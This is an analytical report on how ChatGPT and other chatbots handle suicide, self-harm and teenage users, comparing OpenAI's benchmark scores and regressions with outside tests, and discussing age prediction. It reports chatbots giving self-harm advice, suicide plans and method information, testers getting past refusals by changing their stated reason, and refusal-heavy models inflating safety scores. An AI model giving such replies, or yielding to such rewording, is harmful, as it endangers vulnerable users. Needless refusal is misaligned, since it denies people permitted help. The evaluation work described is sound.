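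The 91% score comes from conversations that OpenAI picked because its models tended to handle them badly, so it does not mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users. The score is more useful for comparing versions. Failures fell from 23% to 9%, a cut of about 61%, which is close to the estimate from real use.

The improvement looks smaller on the Production Benchmarks, which count a reply as a failure only if it breaks a policy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for conversations about self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% for those about self-harm instructions. Failures fell by a little under half in each category.

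Two weeks later, OpenAI published a second set of scores for the same two versions. The score on instructions still rose, from 85.8% to 94.3%, but both versions scored 89.3% on intent, where the first set had shown a gain. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, which could come from changes in the test conversations or the grading model, or from ordinary variation. The evidence that the retrained model was better at withholding instructions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it responded better to people who expressed an intention to harm themselves.

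### How far clinicians agreed

When several clinicians rated the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair agreement. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. For example, two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree on 68% of them. OpenAI didn't publish how many replies the clinicians approved, so we can't work out how far their agreement exceeded chance.

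Random disagreement among experts is unlikely to explain the 52% reduction, because it usually makes two models look more alike. The automated score of 91% means that the grader, itself a language model, judged 91% of replies to comply with OpenAI's guides. If experts disagree about roughly a quarter of replies, the score can't also mean that 91% were clinically correct.

OpenAI used those guides both to teach the model and to track its performance, so a model could score well by learning the guides' mistakes along with their good advice. The results for psychosis and mania suggest some caution about the automated score. It rose from 27% to 92%, an 89% drop in failures, but clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired replies. The two figures can both be right, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated score compared it with the August version of GPT-5. But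 the clinicians' figure is the better guide to how much the replies improved in the judgment of people who treat patients.

### A regression within six weeks

GPT-5.1 Instant followed on 12 November 2025. OpenAI described it as more conversational than its predecessor. It scored 88.3% on difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania, down from 94.4%, and 94.5% on conversations that test for unhealthy emotional dependence, down from 98.6%.

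Unsafe replies doubled in the mental health test, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and nearly quadrupled in the emotional dependence test, from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI called both regressions slight. Changes like these are easy to miss in scores near 100%, so it helps to compare failure rates instead. The new model still did much better on both tests than the August version, and slightly better than the October version on self-harm.

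OpenAI did not say what caused the drops. A more conversational style may have made the model quicker to encourage attachment, but that is a guess.

The reasoning model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, got worse on self-harm. Its score fell from 97.9% to 95.0% on self-harm instructions and from 97.6% to 93.6% on self-harm prompts that included a picture. OpenAI acknowledged the drop on prompts with pictures and said it was working on it. Since OpenAI had been routing people in acute distress to reasoning models, these drops could have affected some of the users most at risk.

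In the same document, OpenAI distinguished these tests from its measurements of live use. The hard mental health conversations are typically very long, and OpenAI inserts bad replies from older models in the earlier turns, so they test whether a model will continue a pattern of mistakes. This is one suspected reason protection weakens in long conversations. To measure live use, OpenAI gives the new model to some users and compares its replies with those the old model gives to others. GPT-5.1 Instant appeared no worse on self-harm, slightly worse on emotional dependence and slightly better on mental health, all with low statistical confidence.

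Live tests give weak evidence because bad replies to suicidal users are rare. OpenAI doesn't publish the message counts or failure rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose each model receives a million messages. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, about 500 of each model's messages would show signs of suicidal thinking. If the old model answers 1% of those badly and the new one 2%, OpenAI would count about five bad replies from the old model and ten from the new one. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in ten even if the models were equally safe, so a live test of this size could easily miss a doubling of the risk.

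### Rules for under-18s

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI revised it to tell models to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. In December, it released GPT-5.2 and added principles for users under 18 alongside it, as Curry reported in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (2025).

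OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August 2026 update, describes how the company applies those principles. Teenagers get stricter limits than adults on sexual content, emotional dependence, eating disorders, graphic violence and access to age-restricted goods. The model should also avoid encouraging dangerous challenges. Software outside the model hides some sensitive material and suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI introduced parental controls over the same period.

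OpenAI published no dedicated tests of how well its models followed its rules for teenage users until August 2026, eight months after the rules became public.

### Notes that carry warning signs between chats

In May 2026 OpenAI sought to keep warning signs from getting lost when a user starts a new chat. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, which are short factual notes about these signs. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT keeps each note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern.

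Suppose a user writes on Monday that they don't expect to be here by summer, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks how to find a new home for their dog. The second message looks harmless by itself. With a note about Monday's message, the model can help with the dog and also ask how the person is doing. The notes carry over the warning signs but not the model's earlier bad replies.

OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about when the system should write a note and how long the model should take it into account. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could do some harm. If it attributes a character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist discussing that character, ChatGPT may treat the novelist as at risk in later chats. In OpenAI's internal tests of ordinary conversations,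 users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

The May updates also included training to recognise danger that builds up within a single conversation. OpenAI reported that "safe-response performance" in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm, and by 52% for harm to others.

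### Over 95% reliable, then 50% better

At first sight the 50% improvement contradicts OpenAI's claim in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. A score of 95% can't rise by half, because it can't exceed 100%. If the May figure is a relative increase in safe replies, the earlier score can have been no higher than about 67%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it can have been no higher than 50%. (The claim would fit a start of 95% only if OpenAI meant that unsafe replies had halved, which would be an odd use of its words.)

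Both claims can be true because OpenAI used different tests. For the October test, it built long conversations from real-world scenarios and reported results for users who asked for self-harm instructions. A model can often identify such a request from the latest message alone. In the May test, the risk became clear only over time, and the model had to detect that an earlier message changed the meaning of a later, ordinary-looking request. A model could therefore pass nearly all of the October test and fail a third or more of the May test.

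The default model had also changed several times between the two tests, so regressions could explain part of the low starting point in May. OpenAI didn't publish the scores from before or after the May update. The 50% is therefore good evidence of progress on a difficult kind of conversation, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT still fails in such conversations. The October figure should not reassure anyone about conversations like Raine's, in which many of the warning signs allegedly came long before the request.

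### The fall in the self-harm score in August 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI added a test in which simulated users talk to the model and adapt to its replies. Its older tests score only the last reply in a fixed conversation, so they miss mistakes in earlier replies. The new test scores every reply and reports the share that break no policy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that the self-harm score on the new test fell from 92.0% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 91.1% for GPT-5.3 Instant. On the older kind of test, it fell from 92.3% to 89.5%. OpenAI had designed GPT-5.3 Instant to give fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends. This may have made it less cautious where caution was needed, though OpenAI did not make that connection.

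The August 2026 safety report gives self-harm scores from simulated conversations for five successive versions. The last column below is calculated from those scores; OpenAI did not report it.

| Version | Score | Unsafe replies | Chance that 20 replies in a row would all comply, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.816 | 18.4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.839 | 16.1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.852 | 14.8% | 4% |
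| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.967 | 3.3% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.901 | 9.9% | 12% |

The June update reduced unsafe replies by more than three-quarters. Unsafe replies then tripled with GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced the June version for paying users. OpenAI described the increase as a statistically significant regression but released the model. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 0.911.

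A fall of less than seven percentage points matters to someone who keeps talking, because the chance that all 20 replies would comply drops from 51% for the June update to 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol (last column).

Real replies are not independent, because a model that has just given a bad answer tends to continue in the same way, and some conversations are much harder than others. Unsafe replies therefore probably come in clusters. If all of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsafe replies fell in conversations where every reply was unsafe, 90% of conversations would contain none. The true share of clean conversations is therefore probably well above 12%, but the ones that go wrong would contain many unsafe replies instead of one or two, which is more dangerous for a suicidal teenager. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply.

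The older test, which scores only the last reply, barely detected the change. On that test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% for self-harm and the June update scored 93.7%.

### Whether the regression reached users

OpenAI reported no rise in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the new models with real users. Its simulated conversations are deliberately harder than real ones, and it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and without the classifiers and other software that ChatGPT uses around the model. A new model could therefore have got worse while that software caught the additional failures. The trial with real users could also have been too small to detect them, for the reason given above.

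OpenAI said it would investigate why its tests and live measurements disagree. It had made the same promise in its March and May reports, but its August report does not explain the earlier discrepancies. Until OpenAI publishes an explanation, the absence of a rise in the live measurements is mildly reassuring at best.

The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that all these scores record only whether a model broke a policy, when the important question is whether its reply helped or harmed the user. A cold reply that gives only a phone number could pass these tests.

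### Why scores from different reports don't compare

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) gives that model a self-harm score of 91.3% in simulated conversations. In the August report, the model with the same name scores 83.9%. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% in March, 92.4% in May and 81.6% in August. The scores most likely fell in August because OpenAI made the test harder. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test conversations change over time.

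Only comparisons within a single report are reliable. In the August report, GPT-5.6 Sol is six points better than GPT-5.5 Instant and nearly seven points worse than the June update. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.1% with the 91.3% from May would suggest almost no difference between those two models.

A low score can also come from a faulty test. When the reasoning version of GPT-5.5 appeared to get worse on hateful content, OpenAI investigated and found that the failures came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. OpenAI also estimates how often some models produce prohibited content on a sample that resembles ordinary traffic. These estimates are closer to an absolute rate than any score on hard cases.

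Small regressions can add up even when none of them looks serious. In the May report, the score for sexual content involving minors fell over four successive models, from 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 90.8%, 84.5% and then 81.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. The share of unsafe replies more than doubled, from 7.6% to 19.0%.

OpenAI compares each new model with the one it replaces. It counts the conversations that only one of the two handled safely, then checks whether they favour one model by more than chance would explain. The last decline, from 84.5% to 81.0%, was within the range that chance could explain, so OpenAI described the two models as comparable. A test against GPT-5.1 Instant might have given a different result.

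An update to GPT-5.5 Instant later in May seems to have fixed most of this. In the August report, the model's score rose from 82.9% to 99.1% after the update, though the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.2%. OpenAI also filters sexual content outside the model, more strictly for users it believes are under 18, so teenagers would have seen less of it than these scores suggest.

### The first scores for under-18s

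The August report was also the first to include tests of the rules for teenagers. These tests draw on some of the hardest examples from real use, including some in which the user tries to get around the rules.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
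| Graphic violence | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

Both new models did worst on eating disorders, where about one in five replies still broke the rules for teenage users. These conversations may be harder because many of the requests, such as for a low-calorie meal plan, are normal for an adult. A model has to recognise when giving a 14-year-old such a plan would be dangerous.

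GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 98.7% for self-harm and 90.1% in simulated conversations come from different tests with different examples, so the higher score doesn't mean that ChatGPT protects suicidal teenagers better than suicidal adults. The lower score might be the better guide to how ChatGPT would respond to a teenager in a long conversation like the simulated ones.

OpenAI described gains in some categories but said it found no statistically significant differences from earlier models. That is hard to reconcile with a rise from 63.5% to 80.8% on eating disorders. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations in the test, but by a rough calculation, a rise that large would fail to reach significance only if there were fewer than about 50.

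### Teenage rules in GPT-6 Astra's training

OpenAI built its rules for teenage users into the later stages of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model applies limits for under-18s more consistently as a result.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six teenage categories. The largest gains were in the two categories that were weakest in August: eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra also scored higher on self-harm in simulated conversations and on a separate test in which no single message reveals the danger.

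A model can raise its safety scores by refusing more requests of all kinds. Astra seems to have avoided this, since OpenAI found that it handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI acknowledged that a general tendency to refuse might explain some of the higher jailbreak test scores of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model released later that month.

The improvement in simulated conversations did not extend to the cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which showed no statistically significant difference from the GPT-5.6 models they replaced. There is no good evidence that OpenAI has reversed the August regression on self-harm in these models. GPT-6 Sol did score higher than its predecessor in all six teenage categories. GPT-6 Luna scored higher in five and slightly lower on self-harm, though that drop was not statistically significant.

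The September scores describe models that OpenAI has since begun to replace. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers updated versions of the two cheaper models and adds a test called MentalHealthBench. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

OpenAI ran Astra's tests for teenage users with the under-18 protections switched on, so the scores don't measure how Astra responds to a 15-year-old whose account OpenAI treats as an adult's.

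## What outside testers found

Outside testers can only write to a chatbot and judge its replies, whereas OpenAI can grade its models on real conversations and see what its classifiers flag. Some testers ask single questions that clinicians have rated for risk, some pose as teenagers, and some simulate users in long conversations. In their tests, chatbots respond much better to explicit statements about suicide than to hints, and some companies' products do far better than others.

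### Single questions rated for risk

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raine family sued OpenAI, the journal *Psychiatric Services* published a study by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and colleagues. Clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, from very low, such as a question about national suicide statistics, to very high, where an answer could help someone make an attempt. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly (HealthDay, 2025).

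Chatbots avoided directly answering suicide-related questions at the highest level of risk but were inconsistent at the intermediate levels, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). ChatGPT directly answered 78% of questions at the second-highest level, 404 Media reports. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found the same weakness in several families of models, whose assessments matched experts' at the extremes but didn't distinguish between the intermediate levels.

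Asking every chatbot the same questions in identical wording, 100 times each, gives a reliable rate for each question. But only six of the 30 questions were at the highest risk level, so the good result there covers very little of what a suicidal person might ask. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* describes reporters getting detailed answers to very high-risk questions from both chatbots.

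A direct answer is sometimes appropriate, since refusing to tell a student how common suicide is protects nobody. When *Beyond Simulations* repeated the 30 questions, the mental-health chatbot Ash never directly answered any at the second-highest risk level, but it also directly answered only about 5% of the very low-risk ones.

### Invented 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) tested ChatGPT using accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. Researchers used a list of 20 prompts for each persona and spent up to two hours with GPT-4o. ChatGPT gave the depressed girl's account advice on self-injury within two minutes of registration and a suicide plan within 65 minutes. When it refused a request, the researchers could easily get an answer by giving a different reason for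 asking. According to PBS, the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed plans.

These conversations prove that the failures were possible on an account registered to a 13-year-old. They can't show how often a real 13-year-old would encounter one, because the testers were looking for failures and kept going after refusals. To measure a failure rate, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, which programmers use to access a model directly. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. The API requests didn't come from the 13-year-olds' accounts, so this rate is little evidence of how well the protections for teenagers work.

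### Whether GPT-5 and its successors did better

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test of OpenAI's update from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It sent both models the same 120 prompts and judged 43% of GPT-4o's replies harmful, compared with 53% of GPT-5's (Landymore, *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*). The group blamed safe completion, which it considered less effective than the earlier refusals (summarised in MLex, *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says*, 2025).

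If the two models were equally safe, a test with 120 prompts per model would still show a gap of ten points or more about one time in eight. The test is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse, but fairly good evidence that it was not much better on these prompts. It can't show that safe completion caused the gap, because the two models differ in many other ways.

Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the group also found GPT-5 encouraged further conversation 99% of the time. This is harmful when the chatbot offers to extend a dangerous plan. But a counsellor would also ask a suicidal teenager another question, so the percentage means little unless we know what the chatbot offered or asked.

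*Beyond Simulations* repeated the group's original prompts on GPT-5 and judged far fewer replies harmful, about 20% on average across self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Such a large difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the testers grade and which prompts they include. As with OpenAI's own scores, comparisons are safest within a single study, and *Beyond Simulations* tested three successive versions:

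| What the testers counted | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to RAND's high-risk questions | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Harmful replies to the Center's self-harm prompts | 12% | 44% | 29% |

On both sets of prompts, GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 recovered about half the loss. RAND had only five questions in its high-risk group, but the decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is too large to come from one or two of them. In OpenAI's own tests, however, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better than its predecessor on self-harm. Employees of Ash's developer led *Beyond Simulations*, which gives them a reason to make rivals look bad, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-5 beat its successors.

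The same study found that GPT-5 and its successors scored close to 100% on two older tests, one of plainly unsafe requests and the other of attempts to persuade a model over several turns. Some of this is real progress, but once a test is public, developers can train on its prompts or similar ones, so a near-perfect score may not carry over to prompts worded differently.

### Four chatbots on teenage accounts

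Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab spent four months testing chatbots for a report they released on 20 November 2025, according to Klein (2025), in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*. They used the companies' teenage protections wherever these existed. The versions appear in Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025):

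- ChatGPT with GPT-5, on teenage accounts with parental controls switched on
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, on supervised teenage accounts
- Meta AI with Llama 4, on teenage accounts
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, without teenage protections, because Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use it

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved at handling explicit statements about suicide and generally responded with crisis resources. Across 13 conditions, including eating disorders and psychosis, they did much worse when a tester revealed symptoms gradually. Gemini encouraged a teenager who described signs of psychosis. Meta AI raised the possibility of an eating disorder, then dropped the subject when the tester denied it. Claude was better at connecting scattered signs and harder to distract, but it treated a possible eating disorder as a digestive problem. Only ChatGPT took the user's age into account.

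The testers rated the risk "Unacceptable" and advised teenagers not to use any of these chatbots for emotional support. Psychiatrists who talk to a chatbot freely can find faults that a fixed list of questions would miss. But the assessment gives examples instead of failure rates, so readers can't tell whether Gemini missed signs of psychosis in one conversation out of 20 or in most, or use the assessment to measure whether a later update helped.

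In 2026, the two organisations tested five AI therapy apps in more than 3,100 exchanges. *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) reports that the apps, although built for mental-health care, were often no safer than general-purpose chatbots.

### The same warning signs, together or scattered

Simulated users let researchers test chatbots in thousands of long conversations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), for example, clinicians wrote ten profiles for a language model to play. The profiles varied in suicide risk and in how openly the person disclosed it.

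In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) scripted the user's messages to isolate one possible reason chatbots miss distress. They worked with three community mental-health support workers in London on a 21-turn conversation in which a young person talks about everyday tasks and mentions five warning signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep or avoiding friends. The signs all come in the last message in one version, and one at a time, every fifth turn, in the other.

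Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each of nine scenarios, from gently suggesting help to putting the user's safety before the task. They expected almost the same response whether the signs came together or apart. The researchers tested six models in June and July 2026, in more than 7,400 conversations:

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs scattered | Suggested some kind of help, signs scattered |
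|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |

Both versions of the conversation are equally long, so length alone can't explain the drop. This adds to the earlier evidence on long conversations by showing that some models respond less strongly because the signs are spread out, even when the earlier messages are still available to them.

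GPT-5.5 did better than its 3% suggests. It suggested some kind of support in 71% of the scattered conversations, though usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. The researchers graded only the reply at turn 21, so a model that urged the user to see a doctor at turn 16 but didn't repeat the advice at turn 21 could fail. Grading every reply would show how much of the gap comes from this.

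### Companion apps in a simulated crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares companion apps with general-purpose assistants. The researchers, from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the nonprofit FAR.AI, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the products' public interfaces. A language model played six people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, who either had suicidal thoughts or were planning an attempt. Another model checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour.

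Replika showed at least five harmful behaviours in 77% of its conversations. Three Character.AI characters, a best friend, a bully and a therapist, did so in 85% to 93% of theirs, and the therapist did worst. Among the assistants, the share was 83% for Grok 4.3, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

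"Harmful" here ranges from playing down a problem to giving suicide methods, so the count alone doesn't show how dangerous a conversation was. In 170 of 240 conversations (71%) with users who were planning a suicide attempt, the companion apps glorified suicide, moved the user closer to acting or gave information about methods.

Recognising a crisis didn't guarantee a safe response. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations, yet did almost as badly as the companion apps. Better detection would therefore do little for Grok's users unless Grok's responses also changed.

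Companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours per conversation with the teenage personas who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, compared with 4.2 for the assistants. Character.AI had already closed open-ended chat to users it knew were under 18, so the results for Character.AI apply to teenagers whose accounts say they are adults. In an earlier test, 90% of companion and emotional-support chatbots backed a harmful idea from a fictional depressed teenager, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*.

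### How far to trust the grading

Most of the large studies use a language model to grade replies, because people can't read thousands of conversations. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, checked their model's ratings against those of 27 clinicians. The correlation was 0.49 between the model and an individual clinician, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.41 between two clinicians. The model was about as consistent with clinicians as they were with one another, which is a low standard. Peart and colleagues cite another study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies and agreed poorly, partly because some prioritized safety and others prioritized keeping the person engaged.

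Liao and colleagues had six experts review the definitions of each harmful behaviour, but that review doesn't show that the grading model applied them correctly. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the large gaps between products.

A grading model might also give higher scores to its own developer's products. Peart and colleagues used a Claude model as the grader, and Claude models came out best. Weilnhammer and colleagues also graded with Claude models, and found Claude Sonnet 4.5 the safest of nine chatbots and Grok 4 the least safe. But Liao and colleagues graded with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and still ranked Claude first, so this bias is unlikely to explain the result.

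Few studies give people the same test as chatbots, but Peart and colleagues describe one that did, using short accounts of mental-health symptoms. Sixteen human therapists responded inappropriately 7% of the time, while the models averaged at least 20%. The models' failure rates should therefore be compared with those of human therapists rather than with zero.

### The companies' objections

Developers object that outsiders test old versions. The objection has some merit for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's GPT-5 study, which appeared on 14 October 2025, 11 days after OpenAI had made a retrained model the default. OpenAI has also since released successors to GPT-5.5, which both Peart and Liao tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. But a newer model can do worse, as GPT-5.1 did. When a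 developer replaces its models every few months, almost any careful study will be out of date when it appears, so the objection is convincing only if the new version does better on the same test.

Another objection is that tests through the API leave out safeguards that users would have. This applies to the Center's 53% figure and to the tests by Peart and colleagues, who also switched off the models' reasoning and used no system prompt. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) ran the same attacks through APIs and consumer apps to measure the difference. A language model played a determined user seeking six kinds of harmful content, including content that could lead a child to self-harm.

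The attacks succeeded in 62% of attempts through ChatGPT's API and 38% through its app, but the app mostly used a different model, so the researchers couldn't tell how much its extra safeguards had helped. For Gemini, the rates were 62% through the API and 67% through the app, so the app gave no visible extra protection. The attacks succeeded in only 5% of attempts on Meta AI's app, which uses a classifier to block many requests before the model can answer. The objection may be fair for ChatGPT, but it isn't for Gemini. It also doesn't apply to Common Sense Media or to Liao and colleagues, who tested the products people use.

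Developers also call the prompts unrealistic. Many of the Center's prompts were blunt requests for dangerous information, and Steel and colleagues simulated someone who keeps pushing, so neither set of percentages measures the risk to an ordinary teenager. The objection is much weaker against Peart and colleagues, whose simulated user never asks for anything harmful. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, clinicians rated only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial, but the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so even believable conversations could be much more dangerous than most real ones.

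Only a review of ordinary conversations could measure how often real users receive unsafe replies, and the companies hold those conversations. In a review by Ash's developer, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with the chatbot. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash offered crisis resources in all six. With only six cases, the true failure rate could still be almost 40%. To show that it was below 1%, reviewers would need about 300 such conversations without a failure. Since only about 1 in 100 of the sampled conversations involved suicide or self-harm, they would have to read around 30,000 to find that many.

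## Telling children from adults

In several of the tests above, researchers registered their accounts with a teenager's age, so the protections for teenagers were on from the start. A real 13-year-old who enters a false year of birth gets none of them, because stricter model rules, alerts to parents and bans like Character.AI's apply only to accounts the company has labelled as belonging to minors. When Meta agreed to child-safety measures in a legal settlement in August 2026, its most detailed commitments were on determining users' ages, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026).

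### Five ways to find out a user's age

The simplest method is to ask users for a date of birth or have them tick a box, but this fails when a child lies. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* tested the teenage version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026. The testers used accounts with stated ages from 13 to 19, and ChatGPT never asked them for evidence of their age. Companies may hold other information that contradicts a false birthdate. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a report on Colorado's privacy law, examines Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI and lists age-related data in network traffic as one way platforms can tell that a user is a minor.

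Age prediction uses information the company already has, such as when someone is active and what they write about. It errs in both directions. A teacher who pastes in eighth-grade homework may look like a pupil, and a 16-year-old who mostly asks about programming may look like an adult. A teenager can avoid age prediction by starting a new account, which has no history to analyse, or by not logging in. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out. OpenAI partly addresses this by filtering output more strictly for people without an account.

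In selfie estimation, software estimates the user's age from a photo of their face. This is least reliable near 18, for the same reason that image classifiers struggle to judge the age of a fictional person. A teenager can also get around it by asking an older sibling to sit in front of the camera.

An identity document gives an exact date of birth, a name and a photograph. The date is seldom wrong, but requiring a document excludes people who have none. Teenagers can borrow or forge one, so a careful checker compares the photograph with a live selfie. *Verifying Age*, guidance from Persona, which sells such checks, recommends starting with a selfie and asking for a document only when necessary, because no single technology is accurate for everyone.

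The phone or app store can also give an app an age range based on the birthdate in the owner's account, so the app never needs the birthdate itself. The range is probably right if a parent set up the phone, and wrong if the child set it up with a false birthdate or is using a parent's tablet.

### OpenAI's system

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as account age, the times of day a user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. Neither document gives the weight of each signal or the threshold.

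If the model classifies a user as under 18, the account stays open, but ChatGPT applies the stricter limits for teenagers described earlier, such as those on graphic violence and sexual role-play. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that since August these accounts have also moved automatically to the teenage version, which adds study tools and, according to OpenAI, shows no adverts. Common Sense Media found no difference between accounts registered at 13 and at 17, so in practice OpenAI only has to determine correctly whether a user is under 18.

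If ChatGPT moves an adult into the teenage version by mistake, it sends them an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. As the system spread, ChatGPT began placing adults in the teenage version, and some felt that verifying their age this way invaded their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

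### The 12% error rate

The error rate most often quoted for this system comes from The Wall Street Journal. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the Journal reported that OpenAI's technology had "at one point" misidentified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Futurism says the Journal's information about the system came from inside sources. OpenAI told the Journal that the system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

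Engadget doesn't report the size of the test or how often the system mistook adults for minors. Without that error rate for adults, it is hard to judge how good the model is from the 12% figure, because OpenAI could reduce that figure at any time by lowering the threshold.

Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million teenage ones, roughly the weekly teenage number Engadget gives. The model scores how likely each account is to belong to a minor, and the system restricts accounts that score above the threshold. The 12% in this table is the only reported error rate, and the others are invented.

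| Threshold | Teenagers missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults' share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% (20 million) | 1% (9 million) | 10% |
| Middle | 12% (12 million) | 3% (27 million) | 23% |
| Low | 5% (5 million) | 10% (90 million) | 49% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 8 million more teenagers and restricts 18 million more adults, a little over two for each teenager. Lowering it from middle to low catches another 7 million teenagers but restricts 63 million more adults, or nine for each. The teenagers who are easiest to identify are caught first, so each further reduction in the number missed restricts more adults per teenager caught.

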